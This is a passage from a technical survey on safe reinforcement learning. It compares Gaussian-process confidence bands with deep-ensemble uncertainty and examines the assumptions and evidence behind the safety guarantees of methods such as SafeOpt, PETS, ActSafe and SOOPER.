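where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest norm such a function can have. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm draws more functions and eventually raises it. The theorem then states that *B* is at least the true norm with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This probability is over the computer's random draws, not the measurement noise or the choice of the true function. It covers the risk that the average of the $q$ norms is well below its long-run value. A separate assumption is that the true function's norm is no larger than that long-run value. With 5,000 random functions and Δ = 10, reducing δ from 10% to one in a million raises the margin only from 0.17 to 0.38, but a smaller δ does not help if the assumption is false. According to the paper, the assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large, there are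 few measurements, and the simulated functions have coefficients that are too small.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest estimate that passed the check was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The paper leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work, but reports no failures in a trial on a real Furuta pendulum.

The later method of Tokmak and colleagues, from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, does have a safety theorem. It replaces the average with a norm near the top of the range. In their experiments, the computer draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm, discards just under 80 of the largest and uses the largest one left. (A neural network's prediction can raise the result but plays no part in the proof.) The theorem says that with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, the estimate is at least the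 true norm with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Adding the measurement noise gives three sources of chance:

- κ, set to 0.01, is the risk that the 1,000 simulated functions are an unrepresentative sample.
- γ, set to 0.1, concerns the true function. The theorem assumes that its norm comes from the same distribution as the simulated norms, and allows it to be one of the 10% that exceed the estimate.
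- δ, set to 0.01, concerns the measurement noise, as in SafeOpt.

With 99% confidence, a run is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is lower than SafeOpt's 99% and also a different kind of guarantee, because the estimate may be too low in run after run if the function for a particular drone has an unusually large norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting, but argue that choosing *B* in advance also restricts which functions are possible, without using any data.

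The algorithm also keeps the smallest estimate so far, so if the estimate is too low at one step, it stays too low for the rest of the run. A corollary in the paper extends the 90% to all steps jointly.

In a test on 200 random functions, the method underestimated the norm for two of them (1%), well within the 10% allowed. But the researchers built those functions in much the same way as the simulated ones, so the test is weak evidence about functions from other sources.

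To explore faster, the method also estimates separate norms in small cubes around the tested settings, since the function may be smoother there than elsewhere. In six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, it improved performance without violating the constraint, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often violated it. All 30 of the method's trials on a real Furuta pendulum were safe.

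### What a clean record can show

One defence of guessed constants is that robots have learned with β = 2 or 3 without crashing. Fiedler and colleagues themselves cite these successes, but elementary statistics limits what such a record can prove.

Suppose each learning run has a probability $p$ of containing an unsafe trial. Then $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean record counts as evidence against that value of $p$ at the usual 95% level. The largest value that remains is

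$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the approximation is good from about 20 runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the drone with two gains) | 95% |
| 3 (GoSafeOpt on the real robot arm) | 63% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 10,000 (each function in the audit, with *B* = 10) | 0.03% |

The drone's 30 safe flights count as one run here because they are not independent: they all depend on the same kernel and β, and SafeOpt uses each flight's result to choose the next one. To support a failure rate below 1% by experiment alone, Berkenkamp and colleagues would have needed 299 runs without a failure, or 8,970 flights. At five seconds each, that is about 12.5 hours of flying, not counting resets. The result would apply only to that drone, with that score and starting point.

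Trying many systems once each does not solve the problem either. In the audit, β = 2 failed in 3.95% of runs on average, so someone who ran it once on each of 20 randomly chosen functions would have a 45% chance of seeing no failures. But one of the 100 functions had a failure rate of 29%.

An experiment without safety violations is even less informative if the researchers first adjusted β until the violations stopped. The unsafe trials during that adjustment count against the method, even if the final experiment has none. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues consider a fair comparison between Real-β-SafeOpt and the guessed versions impossible. They conclude that SafeOpt as people use it produces "cautious" behaviour and does not ensure hard safety constraints. Cautious behaviour may be enough for a robot that can survive an occasional fall, but a patient receiving electrical stimulation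 needs a stronger assurance.

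## Deep ensembles: what disagreement between networks measures

For a GP, a proof connects σ to the error. An ensemble's spread only measures how much the predictions of several trained networks differ, and the evidence that it tracks the error comes from experiments.

### Training the networks

An ordinary regression network outputs one number and learns by reducing its squared error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead had each network $m$ output two numbers, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $v_m(x)$. For each measurement $y$ at an input $x$, training reduces

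$$\tfrac12\ln v_m(x)+\frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\,v_m(x)}.$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors in the second term but increases the first term. With many measurements at one input, the best variance is the average squared error there, so the network learns the noise level from the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random data order. An older method, bootstrapping or bagging, trains each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and in their experiments this made the results worse.

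On regression and classification benchmarks, the ensembles did as well as or better than approximate Bayesian neural networks, which are harder to train. The tests measured calibration in the usual machine learning sense, not uniform coverage. The paper contains no theorem about the spread, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write that it is "not obvious when and why" an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates.

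### Separating noise from spread

The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of its $M$ members. Its mean is $\mu_*(x)=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m(x)$, and its variance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m v_m(x)}_{\text{noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{spread squared}}.$$

Suppose five members predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.14 for the predictions and 0.2 for the noise. More data should bring the predictions together, but the noise will remain. Researchers call the spread of the predictions epistemic uncertainty and the noise aleatoric uncertainty.

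A safety band for the true function $f$ uses the spread, because the noise affects the measurements and not $f$ itself. Separating the spread from the noise also matters for exploration. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) simulated a car that must build up momentum to leave a valley, with more noise in some states than in others. A planner with a bonus for disagreement between networks solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. The same planner succeeded in 8 of 20 runs with a bonus for total uncertainty, which also rewards visits to noisy states.

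The two parts can be hard to tell apart. The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) points out that a model with high bias overestimates the noise. If five networks are too simple to follow a curve, they can all fit the same straight line, and their noise estimates then include the misfit. The spread of their predictions is close to zero, although the line is wrong almost everywhere.

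The noise estimate is also unreliable away from the data, because the training loss doesn't control it there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity at unfamiliar states. To prevent this, they kept it between the lowest and highest values from training. A GP doesn't need this fix, because its variance never exceeds the prior value.

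### Imagined trajectories

In model-based reinforcement learning, a learner fits a model of the dynamics and uses it to predict the outcomes of different actions. Chua and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), whose model is an ensemble of five bootstrapped networks.

To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. For each action, it moves each particle forward by choosing a network and drawing the next state from that network's predicted distribution. It scores the sequence by the average reward over the particles. As in SafeMPC, the controller carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

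PETS can choose the network for each particle in two ways. TS1 draws a new network at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same one throughout. This choice can change the predicted uncertainty considerably. Suppose the five networks predict steps that differ from their average by −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 metres, and these differences add up over time. After 25 steps, the standard deviation of the particles is 0.35 metres under TS∞ but only 0.07 metres under TS1, because most of the differences cancel when the networks keep changing.

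The real dynamics are one fixed function, so a model that errs in one direction will often keep doing so. TS∞ reflects this, whereas a safety check based on TS1 could greatly underestimate how far the system might drift. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the sampling scheme made little difference to the reward, but there was no safety constraint.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses predicted trajectories to train a policy. Its algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), starts from states that the real system has visited and follows the policy for only a few predicted steps, choosing a network at random for each step as in TS1. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gradually raising the number of predicted steps from 1 to 15 worked best. Keeping it fixed at one step retained much of the benefit, but 500-step predictions were too inaccurate for effective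 learning.

### The missing theorem

Nobody has found a checkable condition on the true function that guarantees a finite trained ensemble's error at every input is at most a computable multiple of the spread of its predictions there.

Each qualification rules out something that might look like a guarantee:

- *Checkable:* One can always assume that the band contains the truth, but this assumes the conclusion. A GP's norm bound is hard to verify too, but it is a condition on the function alone, and the theorem derives the band from it.
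- *Computable:* The definition of a well-calibrated model that Wendl and colleagues use requires only that suitable scaling factors exist. A safety test needs their values.
- *Finite and trained:* There are results for infinitely wide networks and for ensembles with added random prior functions, but they do not cover an ordinary ensemble of five trained networks.
- *At every input:* A small average error can hide a large error in a state that the system rarely visits.

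A theorem for MBPO bounds the difference between a policy's predicted and true total reward in terms of the model's average error and how much the policy has changed since it collected the data. The ensemble's spread does not appear in the bound. For full-length imagined trajectories and an unchanged policy, the bound is $2\gamma r_{\max}\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is now the discount factor for future rewards, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\epsilon_m$ the average error of the predicted distribution. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and an average error of 0.01, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. A version for short trajectories depends less on the model's error, but Janner and colleagues note that, taken literally, it implies that the model should not be used at all. They justify short trajectories with measurements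 of how well the model generalises.

Recent theory treats the two kinds of model just as unequally. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a band with uniform coverage and notes that dynamics with a bounded norm in a known RKHS satisfy this assumption. For neural networks, it mentions only that one can recalibrate their one-step predictions, and calibration is a weaker property than uniform coverage.

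### Five networks that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the true function is $f(x)=x$ for inputs between 0 and 1 but rises more steeply above 1, reaching 3 at $x=2$. Five networks perfectly fit data drawn only from between 0 and 1, continue the straight line and all predict 2 at $x=2$. The error there is 1 but the spread is 0, so the band has zero width for every β. If any value above 2.5 is unsafe, the algorithm certifies $x=2$ as safe and violates the constraint when it evaluates that point.

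Real networks rarely agree exactly, but near-agreement causes almost the same problem. With a spread of 0.01, covering the error would take β = 100. An engineer without data at $x=2$ cannot know that β must be this large, and such a large β would make the band far too wide at most other inputs.

A GP has no data at $x=2$ either, but its σ is larger there. With a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a short length-scale of 0.2, the mean and σ at $x=2$ are almost back to their prior values of 0 and 1, even with perfect data between 0 and 1. The noise-free band therefore runs from about −*B* to *B*, which contains the true value of 3 if *B* = 4 but not if *B* = 2. However, *B* = 2 violates the theorem's assumption, because no function of norm 2 under this kernel can reach a value of 3.

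The importance of *B* is even clearer with a long length-scale. With a length-scale of 5, the GP also partly continues the line, and at $x=2$ it has a mean of 1.66 and a σ of only 0.18. But any function that follows the line up to 1 and then reaches 3 has a norm of at least 7.4 under that kernel, so every valid *B* still gives a band that contains the truth. If the engineer guesses *B* = 2, the band ends at about 2.02, and the GP is wrong in the same way as the ensemble.

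The ensemble's prediction of 2 is closer to the truth than either GP's, but the ensemble has no quantity like *B* that limits how far the function can depart from the prediction.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The networks differ because training is random. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) works out the consequences for networks that fit one fixed data set exactly. For example, suppose each member is a linear model with two inputs, and the second input is zero in all the data. Training never changes that input's weight, so each member keeps the weight it started with. If these starting weights have standard deviation α, the members' predictions also have standard deviation α when the second input is 1.

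A Bayesian who gives the same weight a prior standard deviation of τ would report an uncertainty of τ. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the spread is a tenth of the Bayesian value. If the training loss also pulls unused weights towards zero, the members end up with the same value for the weight and the spread disappears. In both cases, a training setting determines the spread. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases.

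All five networks also share a data set. If several noisy measurements near one setting happen to be too high, the networks will all tend to predict too high a value there, and their disagreement will not reveal the error. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* distinguishes this data uncertainty from the "procedural" uncertainty due to random training, and argues that many methods capture only procedural uncertainty. A GP's β has a separate term for measurement noise. Bootstrapping makes an ensemble somewhat sensitive to the data, but gives each network fewer distinct data points.

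*Can we trust our models?* (2026) agrees that a calibrated model's spread cannot represent bias, but argues that in classification one can still trust such a model locally. This defence assumes calibration, which has yet to be established for an ensemble in a safety test. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) calls the assumption that trained models vary in the right way "difficult", although it considers the practical results promising.

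Some ensembles reduce diversity further by sharing most layers and giving each member only a small output network of its own. This saves computation, but if the shared layers discard a relevant feature of the state, no member can respond to it. Training the networks separately removes this problem, though they usually still have the same architecture, loss and data.

### Optimisers find the model's errors

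A policy optimiser compares many policies and favours those with the best predictions, including some that look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose 1,000 policies have the same true cost, and the model's errors for them are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even though the model is unbiased across these policies, the lowest predicted cost will on average be about 3.2 below the true cost, because the optimiser picks the policy with the most favourable error.

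Penalising disagreement discourages policies from visiting states where the networks differ, but not states where they agree on a wrong answer. As the penalty removes the other errors, the optimiser is left with these shared errors to exploit.

How much this matters in practice depends on the method. Janner and colleagues found that the predicted and real rewards of policies on Hopper were highly correlated, with little sign that the policy was exploiting the model. In their other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They attribute the Hopper result to the short model-generated trajectories, which leave less room for errors to accumulate. This is encouraging for reward prediction, but a single badly predicted state can lead to a safety violation while barely affecting the average reward.

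### Measuring the spread on a walking robot

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of an ensemble's spread in a dynamics model. It studies RWM-U, a method by Li, Krause and Hutter that trains a policy for a four-legged robot inside a learned simulator. RWM-U uses five small output networks on top of shared layers, and reduces the reward wherever they disagree. The shared layers hold 89% of each member's parameters.

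Singh tested the released model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each, which he divided into 20 non-overlapping trajectories. For each prediction, he checked whether the error was no larger than the spread. This would happen 68% of the time if the errors were Gaussian and the spread had the right size. For predictions up to 100 steps ahead, it happened 4.6% of the time.

Part of this shortfall arises because RWM-U feeds the average prediction back to all the members after each step of a long prediction. Their differences therefore never accumulate as they do under TS∞. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

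At a single step, every prediction starts from a recorded state, so accumulated error cannot explain the shortfall. Singh compared the mean squared error of these predictions with the value that the spread implies. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two match. He also trained his own versions with shared layers and with five separate networks.

| Ensemble of five | Test trajectories | One-step squared error relative to the spread's prediction | Coverage at 100 steps, members continued separately (target 68%) |
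|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared layers | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Retrained, shared layers | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Retrained, separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |

The separate networks came closest, but their typical error was about 1.6 times as large as their spread implied. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters as the version with shared layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing layers. The numbers in the last two rows are rough because they come from only four test trajectories from two episodes. On a larger set of 20 trajectories, separate networks again did better than shared layers.

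Singh found a different fault in the noise estimate. The released code draws a random prediction from each member's distribution and penalises its squared error, which on average equals $(\mu_m-y)^2+v_m$. This average is smallest when the noise variance $v_m$ is zero, however noisy the data are. The loss of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues does not have this flaw. RWM-U ignores the noise estimate when it trains the policy, but an engineer who used the estimate in a safety band would be relying on a number that training pushes towards zero.

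The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The released model's training data is unknown, so it may include some of the 20 trajectories. Singh did not train any policies, so he could not measure how much harm the errors would do in practice. Li and colleagues never claimed that the spread gives a calibrated interval. Still, the results are clear evidence against treating a dynamics ensemble's spread as a standard deviation without checking it.

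### Ranking and scale

The same spread was good at identifying the least reliable predictions. Over predictions up to 100 steps ahead, Singh measured a rank correlation of 0.90 between spread and error, where 1 would mean that sorting the predictions by spread or by error gives the same order. Some correlation is inevitable because long predictions tend to be worse, but the spread also ranked errors better than the number of steps did.

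The spread between networks can rank settings perfectly by error and still be far too small to bound the error. Suppose the errors at three settings are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and the spreads are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The ranking is correct, but with β = 2 the band misses the truth at all three settings. Dividing every spread by a thousand would leave the ranking unchanged.

A ranking of inputs by uncertainty can be enough for exploration, because the learner only needs to know where it would learn most. Safety depends on the width of the uncertainty band, because the safety test compares the edge of the band with a fixed threshold. The band doesn't have to rank inputs at all, since a band of constant width is safe if it is wider than the largest error.

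No single multiplier corrects the scale of the released RWM-U model's spread at all prediction lengths. Reaching 68% coverage required multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Each length can have its own multiplier, and conformal methods use data to choose such corrections, but their guarantees are weaker than uniform coverage.

The difference between ranking and scale also explains why ensembles can look nearly as good as GPs in exploration experiments. Caron and colleagues compared a GP, a deep ensemble, and a deep kernel, which applies a GP to features computed by a neural network. They tested each on a chain of 50 states, where the learner starts near one end and the large reward is at the other. With each model, the planner received a bonus for visiting states where the model had most to learn.

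The GP and the deep kernel explored only marginally better than the ensemble. Caron and colleagues conclude that the ensemble gives a reliable enough signal for exploration but may not have the same coverage as a GP. They measured how many states the learner visited and how much reward it collected, which doesn't show whether any of the bands contained the true values. Their GP also used a sparse approximation, which the confidence theorem does not cover.

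### The case for ensembles

Despite these weaknesses, ensembles have a large advantage in computation. For the robot with 25,000 data points, one exact GP variance took about 625 million operations. A prediction from five networks with three layers of 500 units takes roughly 5 million, however much data there is, and covers all the state coordinates at once. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* objects that an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for a single network by the number of members. That is a serious burden for very large networks, but the dynamics models in this field are usually small.

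Neural networks can also represent motions that GPs with common kernels model badly. When a robot's foot hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly. A GP with a smooth kernel tends to blur this change, which Chua and colleagues give as a reason to prefer networks. If the kernel is continuous, every function in its RKHS is continuous, so a function with a true jump has no finite norm and no value of *B* is valid. The GP's safety theorem then doesn't apply, so it isn't a reason to choose a GP over an ensemble for such a system.

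Deep ensembles also do well in experiments. In those of Chua and colleagues, a GP method did slightly better than PETS at swinging up a pole on a cart, a task with four state coordinates, but it took too much computation to run on the three larger tasks. On one of these, a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah with 17 state coordinates and six motors, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading method that learns without a dynamics model, and 1/125 as much as another, Proximal Policy Optimization. Networks that represented both noise and disagreement did best in every task except the pole on the cart, so the uncertainty estimates were evidently useful even without a guarantee. A year later, MBPO performed as well on a simulated four-legged robot after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million.

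## ActSafe and SOOPER: theorems that assume a calibrated model

A safety theorem can cover deep ensembles if it assumes that the model is well calibrated. Berkenkamp and colleagues made this assumption in 2017 for their Lyapunov method, which they ran with a GP. Later papers kept the assumption but used neural networks instead. A paper can therefore contain both a safety theorem and a neural network implementation that nobody has shown the theorem covers.

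### How the assumption spread

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, wanted faster learning, not safety. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, plans with the most favourable dynamics that the confidence band allows. It writes every plausible model as

$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),\qquad -1\le\eta\le 1,$$

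where $s$ is the state and $a$ the action, and lets the planner choose η as if it were an extra control. An ordinary planner can then search for good actions and an optimistic model at the same time.

This works only if the band has uniform coverage. Curi and colleagues note that GPs provably meet this condition if the dynamics have a finite RKHS norm, but that neural networks are "not calibrated in general". For networks, they refer to a recalibration method by Kuleshov and colleagues, which doesn't establish uniform coverage.

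The safety theorems of ActSafe and SOOPER, the two algorithms below, assume essentially the same calibration condition as H-UCRL. A confidence band that misses the true dynamics can cause a crash in safe exploration, whereas in H-UCRL it only makes the learner lose reward or time. Both papers refer to Kuleshov's method when they turn to neural networks.

### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) addresses safe exploration in a CMDP. Its algorithm starts with a set of policies known to be safe. In each episode, it runs the safe policy expected to visit the states and actions where its model's predictions are most uncertain, then updates the model. After a fixed number of these episodes, it starts maximising the reward.

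The safe set grows much as in SafeOpt, except that it contains whole policies instead of settings. A new policy joins if the worst-case expected cost of some policy already in the set, plus the largest possible difference between the two policies' costs, stays within the budget. That difference can be large even when the policies are similar. If episodes last 100 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants and the highest cost per step are all 1, two policies whose actions always differ by 0.001 could differ in cost by about 100, which is the most that any episode can cost.

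The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, Lipschitz continuous dynamics and costs, an initial safe policy, and dynamics with RKHS norm at most *B*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget, and after finitely many episodes it finds a policy within ε of the best one it can safely reach. As and colleagues believe they are the first to prove both for model-based learning in ordinary episodes with continuous states and actions. (The Lyapunov method's exploration theorem needed access to any state in the certified region.)

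The number of episodes the theorem requires grows with the sixth power of the episode length. It is about $4\times10^{18}$ for the same 100-step episodes, with two state coordinates, rewards of at most 1 per step, ε = 1, β = 9.2, an information gain of 20 and a single expansion of the safe set.

In practice, ActSafe learns much faster. With a GP model, As and colleagues let it explore a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each, then used the learned model to plan a swing-up. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A variant that used only the GP's mean and ignored its uncertainty incurred costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

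The neural version learns to control a robot from camera images. It drops the allowance for differences between policies and tests each policy directly against the plausible models. These models are the members of an ensemble, and the planner is more cautious where they disagree. The true dynamics will practically never match one of a handful of trained networks exactly, so the ensemble doesn't meet the theorem's condition that the plausible models include the true dynamics.

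The experiments also have a weaker starting point than the theorem assumes. An untrained network can't certify anything as safe, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this to a supervised phase in a controlled setting and note that it is less than 5% of the total data. After that phase, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than earlier methods on a standard set of navigation tasks, over ten random seeds. On a harder set of tasks with sparse rewards, it violated the constraint once.

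### SOOPER hands over to a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, needs no such unsafe phase online. It starts with a cautious prior policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy explores. Before each exploratory action, SOOPER checks whether the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget if it took over right afterwards.

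The check uses a pessimistic estimate of future cost:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, $c$ the cost of a step and λ a penalty weight. The sum starts with the proposed action $a$ in state $s$, and the prior policy chooses all later actions. The states follow the model's mean prediction plus noise. Finding the worst dynamics in the band would be intractable, so SOOPER adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The exploring policy may act at step $t$ only if

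$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost already spent}}+\;\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over and, in the proof, keeps control for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has already cost 6. For one proposed action, the predicted future cost is 2 and the uncertainty penalties add 1, for a total of 9, so the exploring policy may go ahead. A bolder action has the same predicted cost, but it leads to unfamiliar states where the penalties add 3. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over. (All amounts are discounted to the start of the episode.)

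Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for the whole learning process. Their first theorem assumes the following:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has constant variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
- Each coordinate of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most a known *B*, and the kernel is bounded.
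- The prior policy meets the budget from the usual starting states under every model that is plausible before online learning. From any state, its expected future cost under the true dynamics is no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. It also chooses its actions with some Gaussian randomness.
- The model is well calibrated in every episode.

The proof is by induction. Each permitted action leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish, so handing over to it at the next step always stays within the budget. If the band contains the true dynamics and λ is large enough, $Q$ is at least as high as the true expected cost.

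The last assumption follows from the norm bound for a GP but has to be made separately for an ensemble, because a bound on the dynamics implies nothing about how far five trained networks will disagree.

### How large the penalty would have to be

The theorem requires a penalty weight of

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of state coordinates, $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ the larger of the highest cost per step and the kernel bound. The formula reflects how a small prediction error can change the expected future cost. If the predicted next state is off by much less than the noise, the predicted and true distributions of that state overlap almost completely, and the expected cost changes little. The possible change is proportional to the error divided by $\sigma_w$, multiplied by the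 largest cost that could still follow, which is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With γ = 0.99, seven state coordinates, β = 9.2, $\sigma_w$ = 0.1 and $\bar C$ = 1, the weight is

$$\lambda=99\times\frac{(1+\sqrt7)\times 9.2}{0.1}\approx 33{,}000.$$

At this discount factor, a constant penalty at every step adds up to 100 times its size. Even if the real costs are all zero, $\|\sigma\|$ would have to be below about $3\times10^{-6}$ to keep the total below a budget of 10. With noise of 0.1, a GP would need nearly 8 billion measurements at a single point to become that certain about it. Less noise doesn't make the requirement easier to meet, because λ grows as $\sigma_w$ shrinks and has no finite value for a noiseless system.

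Predictions from networks trained from different initializations will usually differ by far more than that. With a weight of 33,000, SOOPER would switch to the prior policy at the first step of every episode, which is safe but gives the learner no data beyond what the prior policy encounters. The learner in the experiments does explore and improve, so the weight used there was almost certainly much smaller.

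Wendl and colleagues treat the weight as a setting to choose. In their test on the cart with a pole, raising the weight made the learner satisfy the constraint more consistently but reduced its reward. As with a guessed β in SafeOpt, tuning the weight by trial and error on a real machine can cause the violations that the weight is meant to prevent.

### Learning to outperform the prior policy

Frequent handovers would keep the learner safe but leave it with the prior policy's mediocre performance. SOOPER therefore trains the exploring policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The last reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have obtained, so training favors avoiding a handover whenever the exploring policy can safely obtain more itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the exploring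 policy to collect data that make more actions pass the check.

This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard deep reinforcement learning can handle. It also removes ActSafe's separate exploration stage, which doesn't use the reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from training, the learner kept incurring high costs on the cart with a pole and on a simulated race car. With the early endings, the learner relied on the prior policy less and less.

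Their second theorem concerns the performance lost during learning. Regret is the difference in expected reward between the best policy that satisfies the constraint and the policy that the learner runs, added up over all episodes. Under the assumptions of the first theorem, and if the best policy stays strictly below the budget and spreads its choices over a range of actions, the regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order

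$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where Γ is the information gain after about $N\log N$ measurements. Wendl and colleagues describe this as sublinear, which means that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

The bound is sublinear in $N$ only if Γ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which depends on the kernel. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition in any dimension. For a Matérn kernel in $d$ dimensions (states and actions together), the newer rate of $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ meets it only if ν is greater than $3d$. With the common choice of ν = 2.5, the bound is not sublinear even in one dimension.

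The constant can be enormous too. The proof compares the best policy's actions with the prior policy's random ones, which introduces a factor of $\exp\!\big(D^2/(2\sigma_a^2)\big)$, where $D$ is the diameter of the action set and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the prior policy's randomness. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and $\sigma_a = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{400}$, or about $10^{173}$. Like ActSafe's episode count, the result shows that learning converges under the assumptions but doesn't give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

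If the prior policy has a higher cost in some states than the best policy, SOOPER may never reach the best policy. In that case, according to Wendl and colleagues, it converges to the best policy it can safely reach from the prior policy.

### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments used prior policies trained in simulators with the wrong physics. The five tasks included steering a point robot around obstacles and driving a simulated race car. The race car's prior policy was trained in a simulator that ignored the interaction between tyres and ground, then used in one that included it. To make the prior policies cautious, the researchers varied the simulator's physics during training and raised the cost wherever the variants predicted different next states.

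The SOOPER paper compares SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior policies. Like SOOPER, SAILR switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for constrained problems and don't guarantee safety during learning. Each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout learning on all five tasks, and on each task it performed at least as well as every other method that satisfied the constraint.

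This test provides limited evidence about the failure rate. The researchers estimated each policy's cost as an average over 128 trajectories, which suits a constraint on expected cost, but single trajectories could far exceed the budget even when the average doesn't. The test also included only 25 runs, with five seeds for each of five tasks. Even if none of the runs failed and all had the same chance of failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance would be 11%.

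Further experiments varied the source of the prior policy and what the learner could observe:

- *Images:* On the cart with a pole, SOOPER learned from three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. It satisfied the constraint and came close to the best possible performance.
- *Recorded data:* On a point-robot task, a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions replaced the simulator-trained one. SOOPER again satisfied the constraint and outperformed the other methods.
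- *Disturbed actions:* The researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1, although the theorem assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state. The constraint still held.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving the arena. The simulated version of this task scores each collision with a tyre by the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision counts for more than a gentle one. Delays in the motors and the motion-tracking system made the real car harder to predict.

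The prior policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while satisfying the constraint throughout learning. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 transitions from the real car, and the constraint held again. This is strong evidence that the method can work outside simulation, at a speed that leaves no time for a planner to search for the worst case at each step. However, five runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the evidence about how often the method fails is weak.

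### What the fallback secures

In all these experiments, σ was the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. The safety theorem therefore applies to them only if the ensemble was well calibrated and the weight λ was large enough. The prior policy does not necessarily make these conditions less important, even though its safety can come from a simulator or recorded data, independently of the ensemble.

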